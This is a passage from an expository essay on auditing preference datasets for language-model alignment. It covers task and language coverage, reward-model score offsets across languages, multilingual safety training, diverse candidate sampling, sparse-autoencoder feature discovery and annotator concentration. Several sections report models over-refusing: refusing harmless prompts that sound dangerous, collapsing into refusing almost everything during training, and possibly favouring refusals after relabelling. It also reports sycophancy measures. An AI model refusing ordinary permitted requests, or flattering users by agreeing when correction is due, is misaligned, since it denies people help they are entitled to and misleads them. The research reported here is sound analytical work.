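| Task | TuluDPO (272,898 pairs) | UltraFeedback (over 60,000) | ORPO (44,218) | HelpSteer2 (10,681) |
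|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | 38.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% | 50.8% |
| Maths | 16.7% | 3.6% | 28.9% | 3.3% |
| Coding | 12.4% | 13.4% | 8.5% | 5.2% |
| Creative writing | 9.8% | 6.3% | 4.9% | 8.6% |
| Reasoning | 9.1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 3.4% |
| Advice | 3.1% | 3.9% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Editing | 1.6% | 2.4% | 1.2% | 2.8% |
| Role play | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.4% | 5.1% |

(A shorter table in the same paper puts maths at only 5.3% of TuluDPO. The figures here come from the full breakdown, which agrees with the paper's text.)

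HelpSteer2 has by far the largest share of role play, but this is about 545 prompts, compared with about 4,100 in TuluDPO. Adding the datasets together would overstate coverage, because TuluDPO already includes many of UltraFeedback's prompts.

To see how these differences affect models, the researchers trained the same models on each dataset with the same settings. They suggest that the number of maths examples matters more than their share of the dataset, since TuluDPO has a smaller share than ORPO but about 45,600 maths examples to ORPO's 12,800. The evidence is mixed, because models trained on TuluDPO did better on MATH, a set of competition problems, while those trained on ORPO did better on GSM8K, a set of school problems. The total size of a dataset is a poor guide to how well it covers a particular subject. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) found that 10,000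 examples from a safety dataset produced a better reward model for safety questions than 140,000 from HH-RLHF.

In the four datasets other than the code one, the reward model FsfairX scored the rejected response higher in 20% to 30% of pairs. Djuhera and colleagues treat such pairs as probable mistakes. Some surely are, but Shen and colleagues cite earlier work in which people agreed on which response was better only 73% to 76% of the time, so a reward model that agrees with 70% to 80% of labels does about as well as another person would. FsfairX was also trained on UltraFeedback, so it isn't an independent check for that dataset.

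The researchers then built a smaller mixture, UltraMix. They kept pairs with a well-written prompt and a chosen response that FsfairX scored above the rejected one, dropped the lowest-scoring of these, and removed duplicates. This version did worse than TuluDPO on coding and on following instructions, so they put back about 17,000 examples, mainly maths and code, and then 3,000 more on information seeking and reasoning. The final version has 190,000 pairs, 30% fewer than TuluDPO.

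Llama 3.1 8B averaged 50.1 across 14 benchmarks before preference training, 54.0 after training on TuluDPO and 56.0 after training on UltraMix. The corresponding averages for Qwen 2.5 7B were 56.6, 59.6 and 62.1. UltraMix also beat TuluDPO on six other models.

The Llama average rose by 0.7 points when the last 3,000 examples were added, but the reported shares imply that UltraFeedback's contribution fell from about 17,000 pairs to about 8,000 in the same step. The rise is therefore not clear evidence that a few labels had a large effect.

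The benchmarks test knowledge, reasoning, maths, code and instruction following, mostly or entirely in English. None tests role play, advice or tone. Filtering by a reward model could easily make a model worse at these, because the reward model is least reliable on topics with few labels, and the labels it rejects may be the only ones that record an unusual but genuine preference.

### Languages and regions

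Four of the five datasets are 96% to 99% English, and the fifth, TuluDPO, is about 12% non-English, mostly French and German. All five are 95% to 98% "safe", meaning that few prompts ask for anything harmful. If language and safety were unrelated, HelpSteer2 would contain between 2 and 21 comparisons that are both non-English and unsafe.

People labelled both HelpSteer2 and its larger successor. According to *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), the successor has 40,476 samples, of which 46.0% are general, 21.9% code, 19.9% multilingual and 12.2% science and engineering. The multilingual subset covers 13 languages, with an average of about 620 samples each. Because "multilingual" is a separate subset from code and science, these shares don't show how many Korean coding questions there are. Annotators' ratings in the multilingual subset also cluster around a tie, so many of those labels record only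 a weak preference.

Guo and colleagues combined non-English data from HelpSteer3 and CARE, another dataset with labels from native speakers, into a training set of 4,885 samples in 14 languages. Chinese has 2,197 samples, Japanese 890 and Arabic 643, together 76% of the set. Dutch has only 50, Vietnamese 43, Polish 42 and Indonesian 41. Across six topics, Indonesian averages about seven samples per topic.

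Developers often fill such gaps by translation. *CONGRAD* (2025) notes that many multilingual preference datasets began as English instructions. For example, *Language Chain in Alignment* (2026) describes using a model to translate 3,000 UltraFeedback comparisons into Chinese, Indonesian, Korean, Swahili and Bengali. The table then shows 3,000 comparisons for Swahili, but they cover what English-speaking users and dataset builders asked about. Questions about Kenyan land law or Tanzanian weddings remain as rare as before. Outsiders also cannot count some datasets because they are unreleased. *CAPO* (2025) lists four efforts to build multilingual preference data whose results had not been released.

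Even untranslated prompts may have little to do with the places where people speak the language. When Guo and colleagues classified prompts by region as well as topic, 13.1% of the regional-knowledge samples were in a language not local to the region they asked about. One Japanese prompt asks which city has Ferragamo's flagship store. The answer is Florence, but the prompt would be counted under Japan if prompts were sorted by language.

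So an auditor who inferred region from language would misclassify at least one regional question in eight. The true error would probably be larger, because many languages are spoken in several regions. The 13.1% figure counts a Spanish question about Peru as local, but an auditor who equated Spanish with Spain would assign it to the wrong country.

Guo and colleagues used these labels to train small models to draw on knowledge from several languages. During training, the model answers each question in a mix of languages, and a program scores each answer by its similarity to a reference answer. A component called a router learns which languages work best for each topic and region. On the Ferragamo question, the model wrongly answered Rome in Japanese and English, but gave the correct answer, Florence, in French.

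Learning which language suits which region raised a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's average over five benchmarks from 28.6 to 32.2. The average was 30.4 when the model answered only in the language of the question, and 31.9 with a fixed mix in which three quarters of the answers were in English, so learning the choice of language added little on average over the fixed mix.

### Reward models outside English

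Thin coverage of a language only matters if it changes what models do. This is hard to establish because languages with few comparisons usually also have little pretraining text. If a model behaves worse in Swahili than in English, either shortage could be the reason. (Researchers call languages with plenty of text high-resource and the others low-resource.)

In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) gave the same content in 23 languages to four reward models and four general models acting as judges. The content came from RewardBench and its professionally translated version, M-RewardBench. On the usual measure, picking the better of two responses, most evaluators were right more than 90% of the time in nearly every language, so they seemed to work equally well across languages.

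Hindi, Arabic and Hebrew responses tended to score higher than English, French or Italian ones with the same meaning. Zhou and colleagues then set a single passing score for all languages, at the median, and found that the share of responses that passed differed by up to 43 percentage points between languages. One reward model scored a bad answer about free speech −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian, so only the Ukrainian version passed.

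More Ukrainian labels might not fix an offset of eight points on every Ukrainian score. When both responses in a comparison are in Ukrainian, the offset cancels out of the Bradley-Terry loss because both scores include it. Comparisons between a Ukrainian response and an English one could fix the offset, but ordinary datasets contain few of them. The offset does no harm in training as long as the model always answers in the user's language. It matters when a company filters responses by score, or when the model can get a higher score by switching languages.

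The scores were higher for languages with fewer pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web (a rank correlation of −0.81 for the reward models). The number of pages is a measure of pretraining text. Zhou and colleagues did not vary the number of comparisons per language, so their study cannot separate the effect of having little pretraining text from the effect of having few comparisons.

High accuracy on M-RewardBench is also weaker evidence than it looks, because none of its languages is low-resource, according to *Lost in Translation* (2026). The same limit applies to *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026), which reports accuracies of 65% to 69% at predicting human preferences in German, French, Spanish, Chinese, Russian, Italian and Japanese. This narrow range suggests that preferences carry over well between languages that models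 know well.

### Safety training across languages

The gaps are larger in safety. *LSR* (2026) cites an earlier study in which RLHF reduced harmful outputs by about 45% in high-resource languages but only 20% in low-resource ones. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) finds that teaching a model to refuse in English does not make it safe in other languages, even for the same kinds of harm. It also finds that the training carries over better between related languages, such as Polish and Czech.

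Safety training may also worsen answers to harmless prompts more in other languages than in English. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compared safety-trained models with versions that lacked this training, using harmless prompts that sound dangerous. It used 1,800 test cases in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai, and counted how often a judge preferred the answer from the model without safety training. This happened more often in most of the other languages than in English, and many of them also gained less safety from the training.

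None of these results shows which shortage is responsible. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review of the field, reports that most studies attribute the gap to uneven pretraining, but that both pretraining text and safety data are scarce in African languages. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) traces the gap to prompts in low-resource languages that do not activate the model's English representation of harm, but describes its evidence as correlational.

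Researchers can help separate the causes by testing whether a model recognises harm as well as whether it refuses. To test recognition, they can train a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activity to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which such a probe worked almost as well in low-resource languages as in English, even though refusals fell from 87.9% to 43.9%. This suggested that the models understood the requests but had not learned to refuse them in those languages, which would make safety training the cause.

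The newer paper repeats the test using harmless prompts that closely resemble harmful ones, which makes the two groups harder to tell apart. The probe's score on a standard measure of separation, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, fell by less than 0.04 in high-resource languages and by 0.20 to 0.42 in low-resource ones. So the models were also worse at recognising harm in low-resource languages. This suggests that pretraining causes at least part of the gap, though safety training can also change a model's internal representations.

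The other way is to keep the model fixed and change the data, as *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) does with two models. After safety training in high-resource languages alone, Qwen3-8B still complied with 23% of the harmful requests in MultiJail, a multilingual test. Both models did better when the training data included other languages. Pretraining was the same in each comparison, so the languages in the safety data have an effect of their own.

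### What a hundred comparisons can do

Lin, Son and colleagues (2026) varied the number of comparisons more directly in *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment*. They trained BLOOM, a multilingual model with 7.1 billion parameters, with 100, 8,000 or 40,000 comparisons in a target language.

They tried three starting points. The first was ordinary DPO on the target language alone. The second, multitask training, first trains the model on comparisons from several other languages together. The third, meta-learning, also uses the other languages, but prepares the model to learn quickly from a few examples. It looks for starting parameters $\omega$ that solve

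$$\min_{\omega}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(\omega-\alpha\nabla\mathcal{L}(\omega;\tau);\,\tau\big)\Big]$$

Here $\tau$ is a language and $\mathcal{L}$ is the DPO loss on its comparisons. The expression inside the brackets is the loss after one trial training step of size $\alpha$ on that language. Training therefore favours a starting point from which one step helps a lot. Setting $\alpha=0$ gives multitask training.

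The table shows how often a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's, so 50% means no improvement.

| Language | Comparisons | DPO alone | Multitask first | Meta-learning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 100 | 52.1% | 58.5% | 59.9% |
| French | 8,000 | 64.9% | 56.9% | 65.2% |
| French | 40,000 | 67.4% | 73.7% | 71.4% |
| Catalan | 100 | 50.4% | 53.6% | 55.9% |
| Catalan | 8,000 | 59.5% | 63.9% | 66.8% |
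| Catalan | 40,000 | 68.2% | 71.1% | 68.2% |
| Romanian | 100 | 57.3% | 58.2% | 62.8% |
| Romanian | 8,000 | 59.1% | 63.0% | 64.5% |
| Romanian | 40,000 | 65.3% | 69.6% | 67.3% |

Training on 100 comparisons alone barely improved the model in French and Catalan. The improvement with 8,000 comparisons can't come from more pretraining text, because the pretrained model is the same throughout. It may not come from preference data alone, though, since the number of supervised examples may have increased too. With only 100 comparisons, training on other languages first helped more than the target language's own labels did for French and Catalan, but less for Romanian.

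The advantage was larger in a Gemma model with only 270 million parameters. After 100 Indonesian comparisons, the win rates were 49% with DPO alone, 64% with multitask training and 77% with meta-learning. The small model's results were also erratic. With DPO alone in French, its win rate was 54% after 100 comparisons, 56% after 4,000 and 54% after 40,000.

BLOOM learned French about equally well whether it first went through meta-learning on Romance languages, on a mix including Vietnamese and Arabic, or on a mix including Chinese and Bengali. This seems to conflict with the finding that refusals carry over better between related languages, but general answer quality and refusals may well transfer differently.

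The first thousand or so examples bring most of the benefit in other studies too. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025) tested well-resourced European languages. Using 1,000 prompts per language raised the win rate by 7.7 points, and going from 1,000 to 5,000 added only 1.2. *MPO* (2025) also reports diminishing returns for safety training, and some standard methods got worse with too much machine-translated data.

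The judge in the meta-learning study was a reward model trained on the full version of the same dataset, so a high win rate means that the outputs match that dataset's preferences, not necessarily those of French or Catalan speakers. An average win rate can also hide a change in one narrow behaviour. For example, Lin, Son and colleagues measured how often BLOOM refused ordinary prompts. In French, the original model never refused, but after DPO on 100 comparisons it refused 1.7% of about 1,000 prompts. This rate comes from a single training run, and another run might have given a different one.

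## Checking what the paired responses allow annotators to express

A count of prompts can greatly overstate what a dataset covers. Suppose a developer collects 10,000 comparisons about messages to bereaved people, and the model that writes the candidate replies mentions faith once in a thousand replies. If it writes the two replies in each pair independently, only about 20 pairs offer a choice between a religious reply and a secular one (10,000 × 2 × 0.001 × 0.999). In nearly all the others, both replies are secular, so an annotator who wants a religious one cannot choose it. An audit by topic would show 10,000 comparisons on bereavement, but so few compare religious with secular comfort that one or two annotators could determine which kind the dataset favors.

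If no pair differs in this way, the coverage condition of Zhu and colleagues fails. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) requires more generally that the differences between paired responses together span the feature space. Otherwise, some of the weights that make up a score remain undetermined.

If annotators compared religious replies with curt ones, and curt ones with secular ones, the labels together give some indirect evidence of how religious and secular replies rank. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that scores are comparable only between responses or features connected by comparisons like these. In a simulation in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026), accuracy was reliably poor when the comparisons were poorly connected, but good connections did not guarantee good accuracy.

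### What people chose and what models wrote

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, studied how often this problem arises with everyday prompts. They used two dimensions of values the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress individual autonomy and tolerance.

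The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples of 3,000 adults each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, 15,000 people in total. Each person saw 20 of 60 prompts, such as "Help me talk to my mom" and "Who were the Normans?", and chose one of four short responses to each. The researchers had selected three of the responses by hand, one from each end of a value dimension and one balanced between the two ends. The fourth was the ordinary answer from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Seventy percent of the response sets varied along one of the two Inglehart-Welzel dimensions, and the rest concerned gender roles or individualism.

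A choice scored 1 if the response was secular-rational or self-expressive, 0.5 if it was balanced, and 0 if it was traditional or survival-oriented. Each person's score on a dimension was the average of their choices. In all five countries, scores spread widely around a centre near 0.5. The distributions were similar across countries, so most of the variation was between people within a country.

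The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 models, including versions of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama. GPT-4o classified each answer by which side of the balanced response it fell on. It classified 80% to 91% of the hand-selected responses correctly, depending on the language and dimension. In English, all the models scored almost exclusively on the secular-rational and self-expression side. French, Italian and Portuguese answers leaned the same way, though less strongly, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

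According to Zhang and colleagues, the models' English responses match only 41% of human preference scores. They took the lowest model score on each of two dimensions and counted the people who scored at least that high on both. The other 59% scored below every model on at least one dimension. This doesn't mean that 59% of people dislike what chatbots write, because the main analysis leaves out every case in which someone picked Llama's ordinary answer. People picked that answer 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India.

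Excluding Llama's answer makes sense because it was usually secular-rational or self-expressive, so keeping it would have given people two options of that kind and only one of the opposite kind. When the researchers did include it, scores shifted towards self-expression, but a substantial group in each country stayed on the survival side. However, an American participant saw only about 14 sets on the two dimensions, perhaps seven on each, and the exclusion left on average fewer than three of those seven choices. People who picked at random among the three curated responses would also average 0.5, and with three choices each their scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.24. Some of the spread between people is therefore probably noise, and the 41% is less certain than the finding that the models all lean the same way.

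### Asking one model for several different answers

Annotators usually see at most four candidate responses. Zhang and colleagues measured how often a set of four, sampled independently from one model, contained at least one response expressing a given value. Averaged over the models, 15% of sets contained a traditional response and 30% contained a survival-oriented one. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, did not reliably help. When the researchers sampled four GPT-4o replies to "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", all four began with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind.

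Extra samples are an inefficient remedy. If each response has a chance $p$ of being traditional, a set of $n$ independent responses contains at least one with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With four responses and a result of 15%, $p$ is about 4%. At that rate, it would take 23 responses per prompt to reach 60%, and more if some prompts almost never produce a traditional answer.

Zhang and colleagues reached 60% with four responses. They asked one model to write all the responses together, with the instruction to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values". The model can use its earlier answers as context for each new one, so it is less likely to repeat itself. The researchers call this negatively correlated sampling. Coverage of survival values rose to 53%, although the instruction mentioned neither kind of value. For the procrastination prompt, one GPT-4o reply now suggested discussing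 the unfinished task, another recommended working on it for five minutes, and a third said life isn't all about productivity.

### Training on both kinds of candidates

To find out whether this affects training, the researchers took 5,463 prompts from PRISM, a dataset of conversations between 1,500 people and chatbots, largely about values and controversial subjects. They compared three sources of candidate responses: independent samples from Llama 3.3 70B, PRISM's original responses from 21 models, and sets of responses that Llama 3.3 70B wrote together. GPT-4o picked the response in each set that best expressed a target value and broke ties at random.

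The researchers then trained models on these choices and asked GPT-4o whether the trained or the original model's answers better expressed the target value. The table shows the trained model's win rate for Llama 3.1 8B after supervised fine-tuning and DPO, where 50% means no change.

| Target value | One model, independent samples | 21 models, independent samples | One model, written together |
|---|---|---|---|
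| Secular-rational | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |
| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |

The prompts and the judge are the same in every column, so the differences between columns must come from the candidate responses. When all four candidates express much the same values, the judge's choice is nearly random and the labels contain no consistent pattern for the model to learn.

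The full experiment had 32 combinations of target value, training method and model size, and the sets of responses written together gave the best result in 31. The exception was an attempt to steer the 8B model towards survival values by putting ten examples in its prompt. Still, the paper's claim that standard methods "cannot learn" these preferences from ordinary candidates is too strong, because win rates for survival values reached 65% with PRISM's original responses.

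The reinforcement learning runs also exaggerate the advantage somewhat. With independently sampled candidates, some models collapsed into refusing or answering "no" to almost everything. To prevent this, the researchers usually increased those runs' penalty for moving away from the reference model, by up to eight times. The stronger penalty also lowers the win rate. The DPO runs in the table all used the same penalty.

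On 120 comparisons that the researchers labelled by hand, the judge was 86% accurate for the traditional dimension and 78% accurate for the survival one. Zhang and colleagues argue that these errors matter little, because the same judge chose the labels and graded the results, and they were testing whether a model could learn that judge's preferences at all. This argument convincingly explains why ordinary candidates fail, but it is less reassuring about the successes, since no person checked in these experiments whether the trained models' answers were what people with traditional values would want. The researchers also acknowledge that they tested diverse sampling on only two broad dimensions, which cannot represent all the ways preferences differ.

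### The Community Alignment dataset

Zhang and colleagues used their sampling method to build a public dataset, Community Alignment. It has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the same five countries, and 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. HH-RLHF has 169,352 comparisons, all in English. Community Alignment's annotators followed their own opinions instead of a company's rules, and they explained 44% of their choices in writing. At least ten people labelled each of 2,582 prompts, and the dataset records which labels came from the same person.

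Some gaps remain. The researchers used Llama to write many of the opening prompts and told it to avoid politics, health and human rights, where people's values probably conflict most. But annotators also wrote their own prompts, and their instructions encouraged them to discuss religion, politics and family. Llama 3.3 70B wrote all the candidate responses, so any contrast it doesn't produce when asked for "diverse values" is likely to be rare in the dataset.

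Agreement with the user may be one such contrast. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user when the context calls for correction or pushback. They used a language model to rate, on a seven-point scale, how much each response in three datasets agreed with the user.

| Dataset | Pairs graded | Both responses equally agreeable | Preferred response more agreeable, minus less agreeable |
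|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 18,060 | 39.6% | +10.6 points |
| LMArena | 12,759 | 51.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 32,891 | 69.8% | +1.5 points |

Pairs in which both responses agree with the user equally reveal little or nothing about whether people like agreement. Community Alignment has the largest share of these tied pairs, even though its builders set out to make responses diverse, so asking for diverse values evidently doesn't make responses differ in every respect. Whether annotators favor the more agreeable response also depends on the dataset. When a user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the more agreeable response had a 23.4-point advantage on LMArena and a 2.3-point disadvantage in Community Alignment.

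A developer can also make the two responses in every pair express opposing values. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) started from the survey answers of 2,000 people in 20 countries. Language models turned each person's answers into prompts with two responses, one in line with the person's stated values and one opposed to them, producing about 500,000 comparisons. Evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan judged models trained on these data to be more typical of their countries' values than the comparison models.

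Nobody chose between the responses in PLURAL's training pairs. The labels rest on the assumption that survey answers predict which chatbot reply a person would prefer. The YouGov survey gives some reason to doubt this, because the Inglehart-Welzel dimensions did not distinguish the five countries when people chose replies to everyday prompts, though they distinguish countries well in the World Values Survey.

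### Finding differences that nobody specified

The researchers discussed so far decided in advance which difference to look for. In a study presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, Movva and colleagues developed a method for discovering differences from the data. They applied it to English conversations, after removing questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding problems.

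The method first represents the meaning of each response as an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers. It then subtracts response B's embedding from response A's to get $e_\Delta=e_A-e_B$, which cancels out much of what the two responses share.

A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then summarizes this difference with a few features and tries to rebuild it from them. Leaving out constant terms, it computes

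$$z=\text{top}_K(W_1e_\Delta),\qquad \hat e_\Delta=W_2z$$

Training adjusts the matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ to bring $\hat e_\Delta$ close to $e_\Delta$. The list $z$ has 32 features, and $\text{top}_K$ sets all but the largest values to zero, leaving about four for an average pair. A positive value means response A has more of the feature, and a negative value means response B does.

The features have no names at this point, so GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and writes a short description of it, such as "uses emojis". A smaller model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the description only if the model's answers correlate significantly with the feature's values. On average, about 20 of the 32 features in each dataset pass. The descriptions are approximate, with a mean correlation of 0.33, so Movva and colleagues recommend reading the underlying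 examples too.

Checking what responses differ on doesn't require labels, so a developer can generate candidate responses, check them and revise the sampling before paying annotators. PRISM and Community Alignment show how much the sampling matters. Annotators for both datasets were told to start conversations about their values, but PRISM's responses differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the subject at all. Community Alignment's responses differ more in content, for instance in whether they recommend luxury or budget options.

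### What the annotators preferred

The labels come in at the last step. Movva and colleagues call a feature an expressed preference if it predicts which response annotators chose. For each feature $j$ they fit a logistic regression:

$$\Pr(A\text{ preferred})=\sigma(\alpha+\beta_jz_j+\gamma\,\ell_\Delta)$$

Here $\ell_\Delta$ is the difference in word count. Annotators often favour longer responses, so without this term a feature could appear popular only because longer responses tend to have it. The coefficient $\beta_j$ describes the feature's association with the annotator's choice when both responses are the same length, and $\alpha$ is a constant.

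The researchers convert the result into a change in win rate, comparing pairs in which response A has more of the feature with pairs in which B does. A change of −31 points therefore means that a response with the feature wins about 35% of the time against an equally long response without it, and loses about 65%. Some of the findings:

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate | Share of pairs |
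|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the user's request | −31 points | 16% |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 | 45% |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing | −14 | 9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request instead of refusing | −34 | 27% |
| Community Alignment | Promotes traditional, cautious choices that respect authority | +17 | 20% |
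| Community Alignment | Offers cultural or spiritual reflections instead of practical details | −25 | 27% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 | 13% |

LMArena and HH-RLHF conflict over refusals, but their refusal features are not identical, because the autoencoder learns a separate set of features for each dataset. To compare datasets more fairly, the researchers chose general features and had a language model mark them in 10,000 random pairs from each dataset. The conflicts persisted. For example, flippant jokes raised the win rate in LMArena and Reddit but lowered it in HH-RLHF.

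The rows on tradition and spirituality show why features need careful wording. Annotators in Community Alignment tended to favour traditional advice, a preference that ordinary sampling might have given them few chances to express. They disliked spiritual reflections, but the feature contrasts these with practical details. They may have wanted practical help, so the result doesn't show whether they would prefer a religious condolence to an equally practical secular one. The average also hides differences between annotators, because the strength of this preference varied significantly with their political orientation.

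Movva and colleagues caution that their features correlate with people's choices but may not have caused them. The examples for sustainability suggest that its 34-point drop came from annotators rejecting digressions. One user asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, and the rejected response recommended renting or buying second-hand for the sake of the environment. Asking a model for diverse values probably produced many such digressions. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since about 75% of Community Alignment's annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning.

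Even if paired responses differ in whether they mention sustainability, a reward model can still learn to penalize mentions of it where they are relevant. This can happen when few pairs include a relevant mention, because the labels then provide little evidence against the penalty.

### How much the features explain

Movva and colleagues compared their features with a reward model trained on the same data. They used AUC, the probability that a predictor gives a higher score to a randomly chosen pair in which response A won than to one in which response B won, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Across five datasets, the features averaged 0.672 and the reward model 0.766. On average, the features achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing.

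The share varied widely between datasets. On LMArena, the features scored 0.700 and the reward model 0.716. On HH-RLHF, the scores were 0.587 and 0.789, so the features achieved only 30% of the reward model's improvement. Much of what HH-RLHF's annotators rewarded is therefore missing from the list of features. This may be partly because the method uses only the responses, and whether a refusal is welcome depends on the prompt. Adding information about how prompts and responses interact improved predictions for HH-RLHF but did not close the gap.

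The researchers separately checked the features against annotators' written explanations in Community Alignment, which the method had not used. An annotator's explanation matched at least one of the pair's four active features in 60.4% of 5,000 cases, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features.

Rare contrasts are harder to find. With only 32 features, the autoencoder mostly learns common differences, and the rarest in the published tables appear in about 1% of pairs. In a dataset of 100,000 pairs, that would be 1,000, far more than the 20 bereavement comparisons at the start of this section. Increasing the number of features to 128 raised the number of distinct features in Community Alignment from 24 to 72, but many of the others were redundant. For a contrast already known to matter, it would be better to have a model or a person mark every relevant pair and count the pairs whose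 responses differ on it.

### Relabelling a thousand votes

Movva and colleagues looked at the LMArena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest. Typically, one response declined a toxic request and the other complied, and voters overwhelmingly chose the one that complied. The researchers reversed the labels on up to 1,000 of these pairs, trained a reward model based on Llama 3.2 3B, and tested it on RewardBench 2.

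Without the changes, the reward model picked the right answer to 8.9% of the safety questions, well below the 25% expected from guessing. With 1,000 labels reversed, it picked the right answer to 46.2%. This increase of 37 percentage points is the paper's "37%" safety gain. Accuracy on the other subjects, including maths and instruction following, did not change significantly.

The votes came from two public releases with roughly 240,000 comparisons before filtering, so a small share of the labels had a large effect. The refusal feature appears in 16% of LMArena's pairs, and the experiment shows that a thousand carefully chosen labels can matter a great deal even when many others cover the same behaviour. Reversing a label is also a stronger change than deleting it, because it adds evidence for the opposite preference.

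Movva and colleagues did not train a language model with the new reward model, so its effect on a chatbot's behaviour is unknown. A chatbot trained with it might refuse more harmless requests, which tests of maths and instruction following would miss. In one of the pairs where the refusal feature is strongest, the prompt asks for a darkly comic interview with a plane crash survivor who seems to have eaten the other passengers. Voters preferred the response containing the interview, and reversing that label trains the reward model to favour the refusal.

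## Counting the annotators behind the labels

One person can supply thousands of the labels in a preference dataset. While collecting HH-RLHF, Anthropic found that its roughly 20 most prolific crowdworkers had supplied about 80% of the data, as Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) report in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The public dataset has 169,352 comparisons, so if that pattern held to the end, each of the 20 supplied about 6,800 on average. Counts of topics, languages and features can't reveal this concentration, so an audit also has to count annotators.

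### Four measures

In the condolence example, five people gave twelve labels, with a mean of 2.4 per annotator and a median of 1. A mean well above the median suggests that a few people gave many of the labels, and the most active annotator did give 8 of the 12, or 67%.

The effective number of annotators combines everyone's shares into one figure. If annotator $i$ gave a share $p_i$ of the labels, it is

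$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}=\frac{1}{(8/12)^2+4\,(1/12)^2}=\frac{144}{68}\approx 2.1$$

If the five annotators had contributed equally, the result would be 5. The actual labels are about as concentrated as if two people had split the work evenly.

These three measures use only the number of labels each person gave. The fourth leaves out each annotator in turn and recalculates the result, which here is the score gap between the religious and secular replies.

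| Annotator left out | Religious wins–losses | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10–2 | 1.61 |
| The one with eight labels | 2–2 | 0 |
| One of the two others who chose the religious reply | 9–2 | 1.50 |
| One of the two who chose the secular reply | 10–1 | 2.30 |

The annotator with eight labels has the largest effect on the gap, but someone with a small share of the labels can also have a large effect. Leaving out either person who chose the secular reply moves the gap by 0.69, although each gave only one label, because the secular reply won so rarely.

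The same recalculations give a more honest error for the gap. A standard method called the jackknife takes the gaps $\hat g_{(i)}$ obtained by leaving out each of the $G$ annotators, and their average $\bar g$, and computes

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{G-1}{G}\sum_i\big(\hat g_{(i)}-\bar g\big)^2}=1.68$$

This standard error is more than twice the 0.77 obtained by treating the twelve labels as independent. The 95% interval runs from about −1.7 to 4.9, so the data are compatible with a strong preference for either reply. The standard error is itself a rough estimate because it is based on only five people.

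To test the effect of leaving out an annotator on a real reward model, an auditor has to retrain the model without that person's labels. Repeating this for a thousand annotators takes a lot of compute, but the auditor can start with the few most active annotators on each topic.

### How many independent labels the data contain

Twelve labels from an effective 2.1 people are worth fewer than twelve labels from strangers, but usually more than 2.1, because people don't always repeat themselves. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between two labels that the same person gives on a topic. It is 0 if they are no more alike than labels from two strangers, and 1 if they always agree. For $n$ labels, the equivalent number of independent labels is

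$$n_{\text{ind}}=\frac{1}{\rho/N_{\text{eff}}+(1-\rho)/n}$$

For the condolences this gives 12 when $\rho=0$, 5 when $\rho=0.3$, and 2.1 when $\rho=1$.

Collecting more labels from the same people helps less and less, because $n_{\text{ind}}$ cannot exceed $N_{\text{eff}}/\rho$. If 100,000 labels come from an effective 20 people with a correlation of only 0.05, they are equivalent to 398 independent labels, and another 100,000 from the same people would raise this to 399. The correlation should be small across a whole dataset, where one person judges recipes, poems and bug fixes, and larger within a topic on which people hold firm views.

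The formula assumes that annotators form their opinions separately. Anthropic discussed difficult cases with its regular workers in a shared Slack channel. When choosing labellers for InstructGPT, the model that preceded ChatGPT, OpenAI applied a soft cutoff of 75% agreement with the researchers' own comparisons (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). Both practices can improve quality, but they also make annotators more alike. The effective number then overestimates how many separate opinions the data contain.

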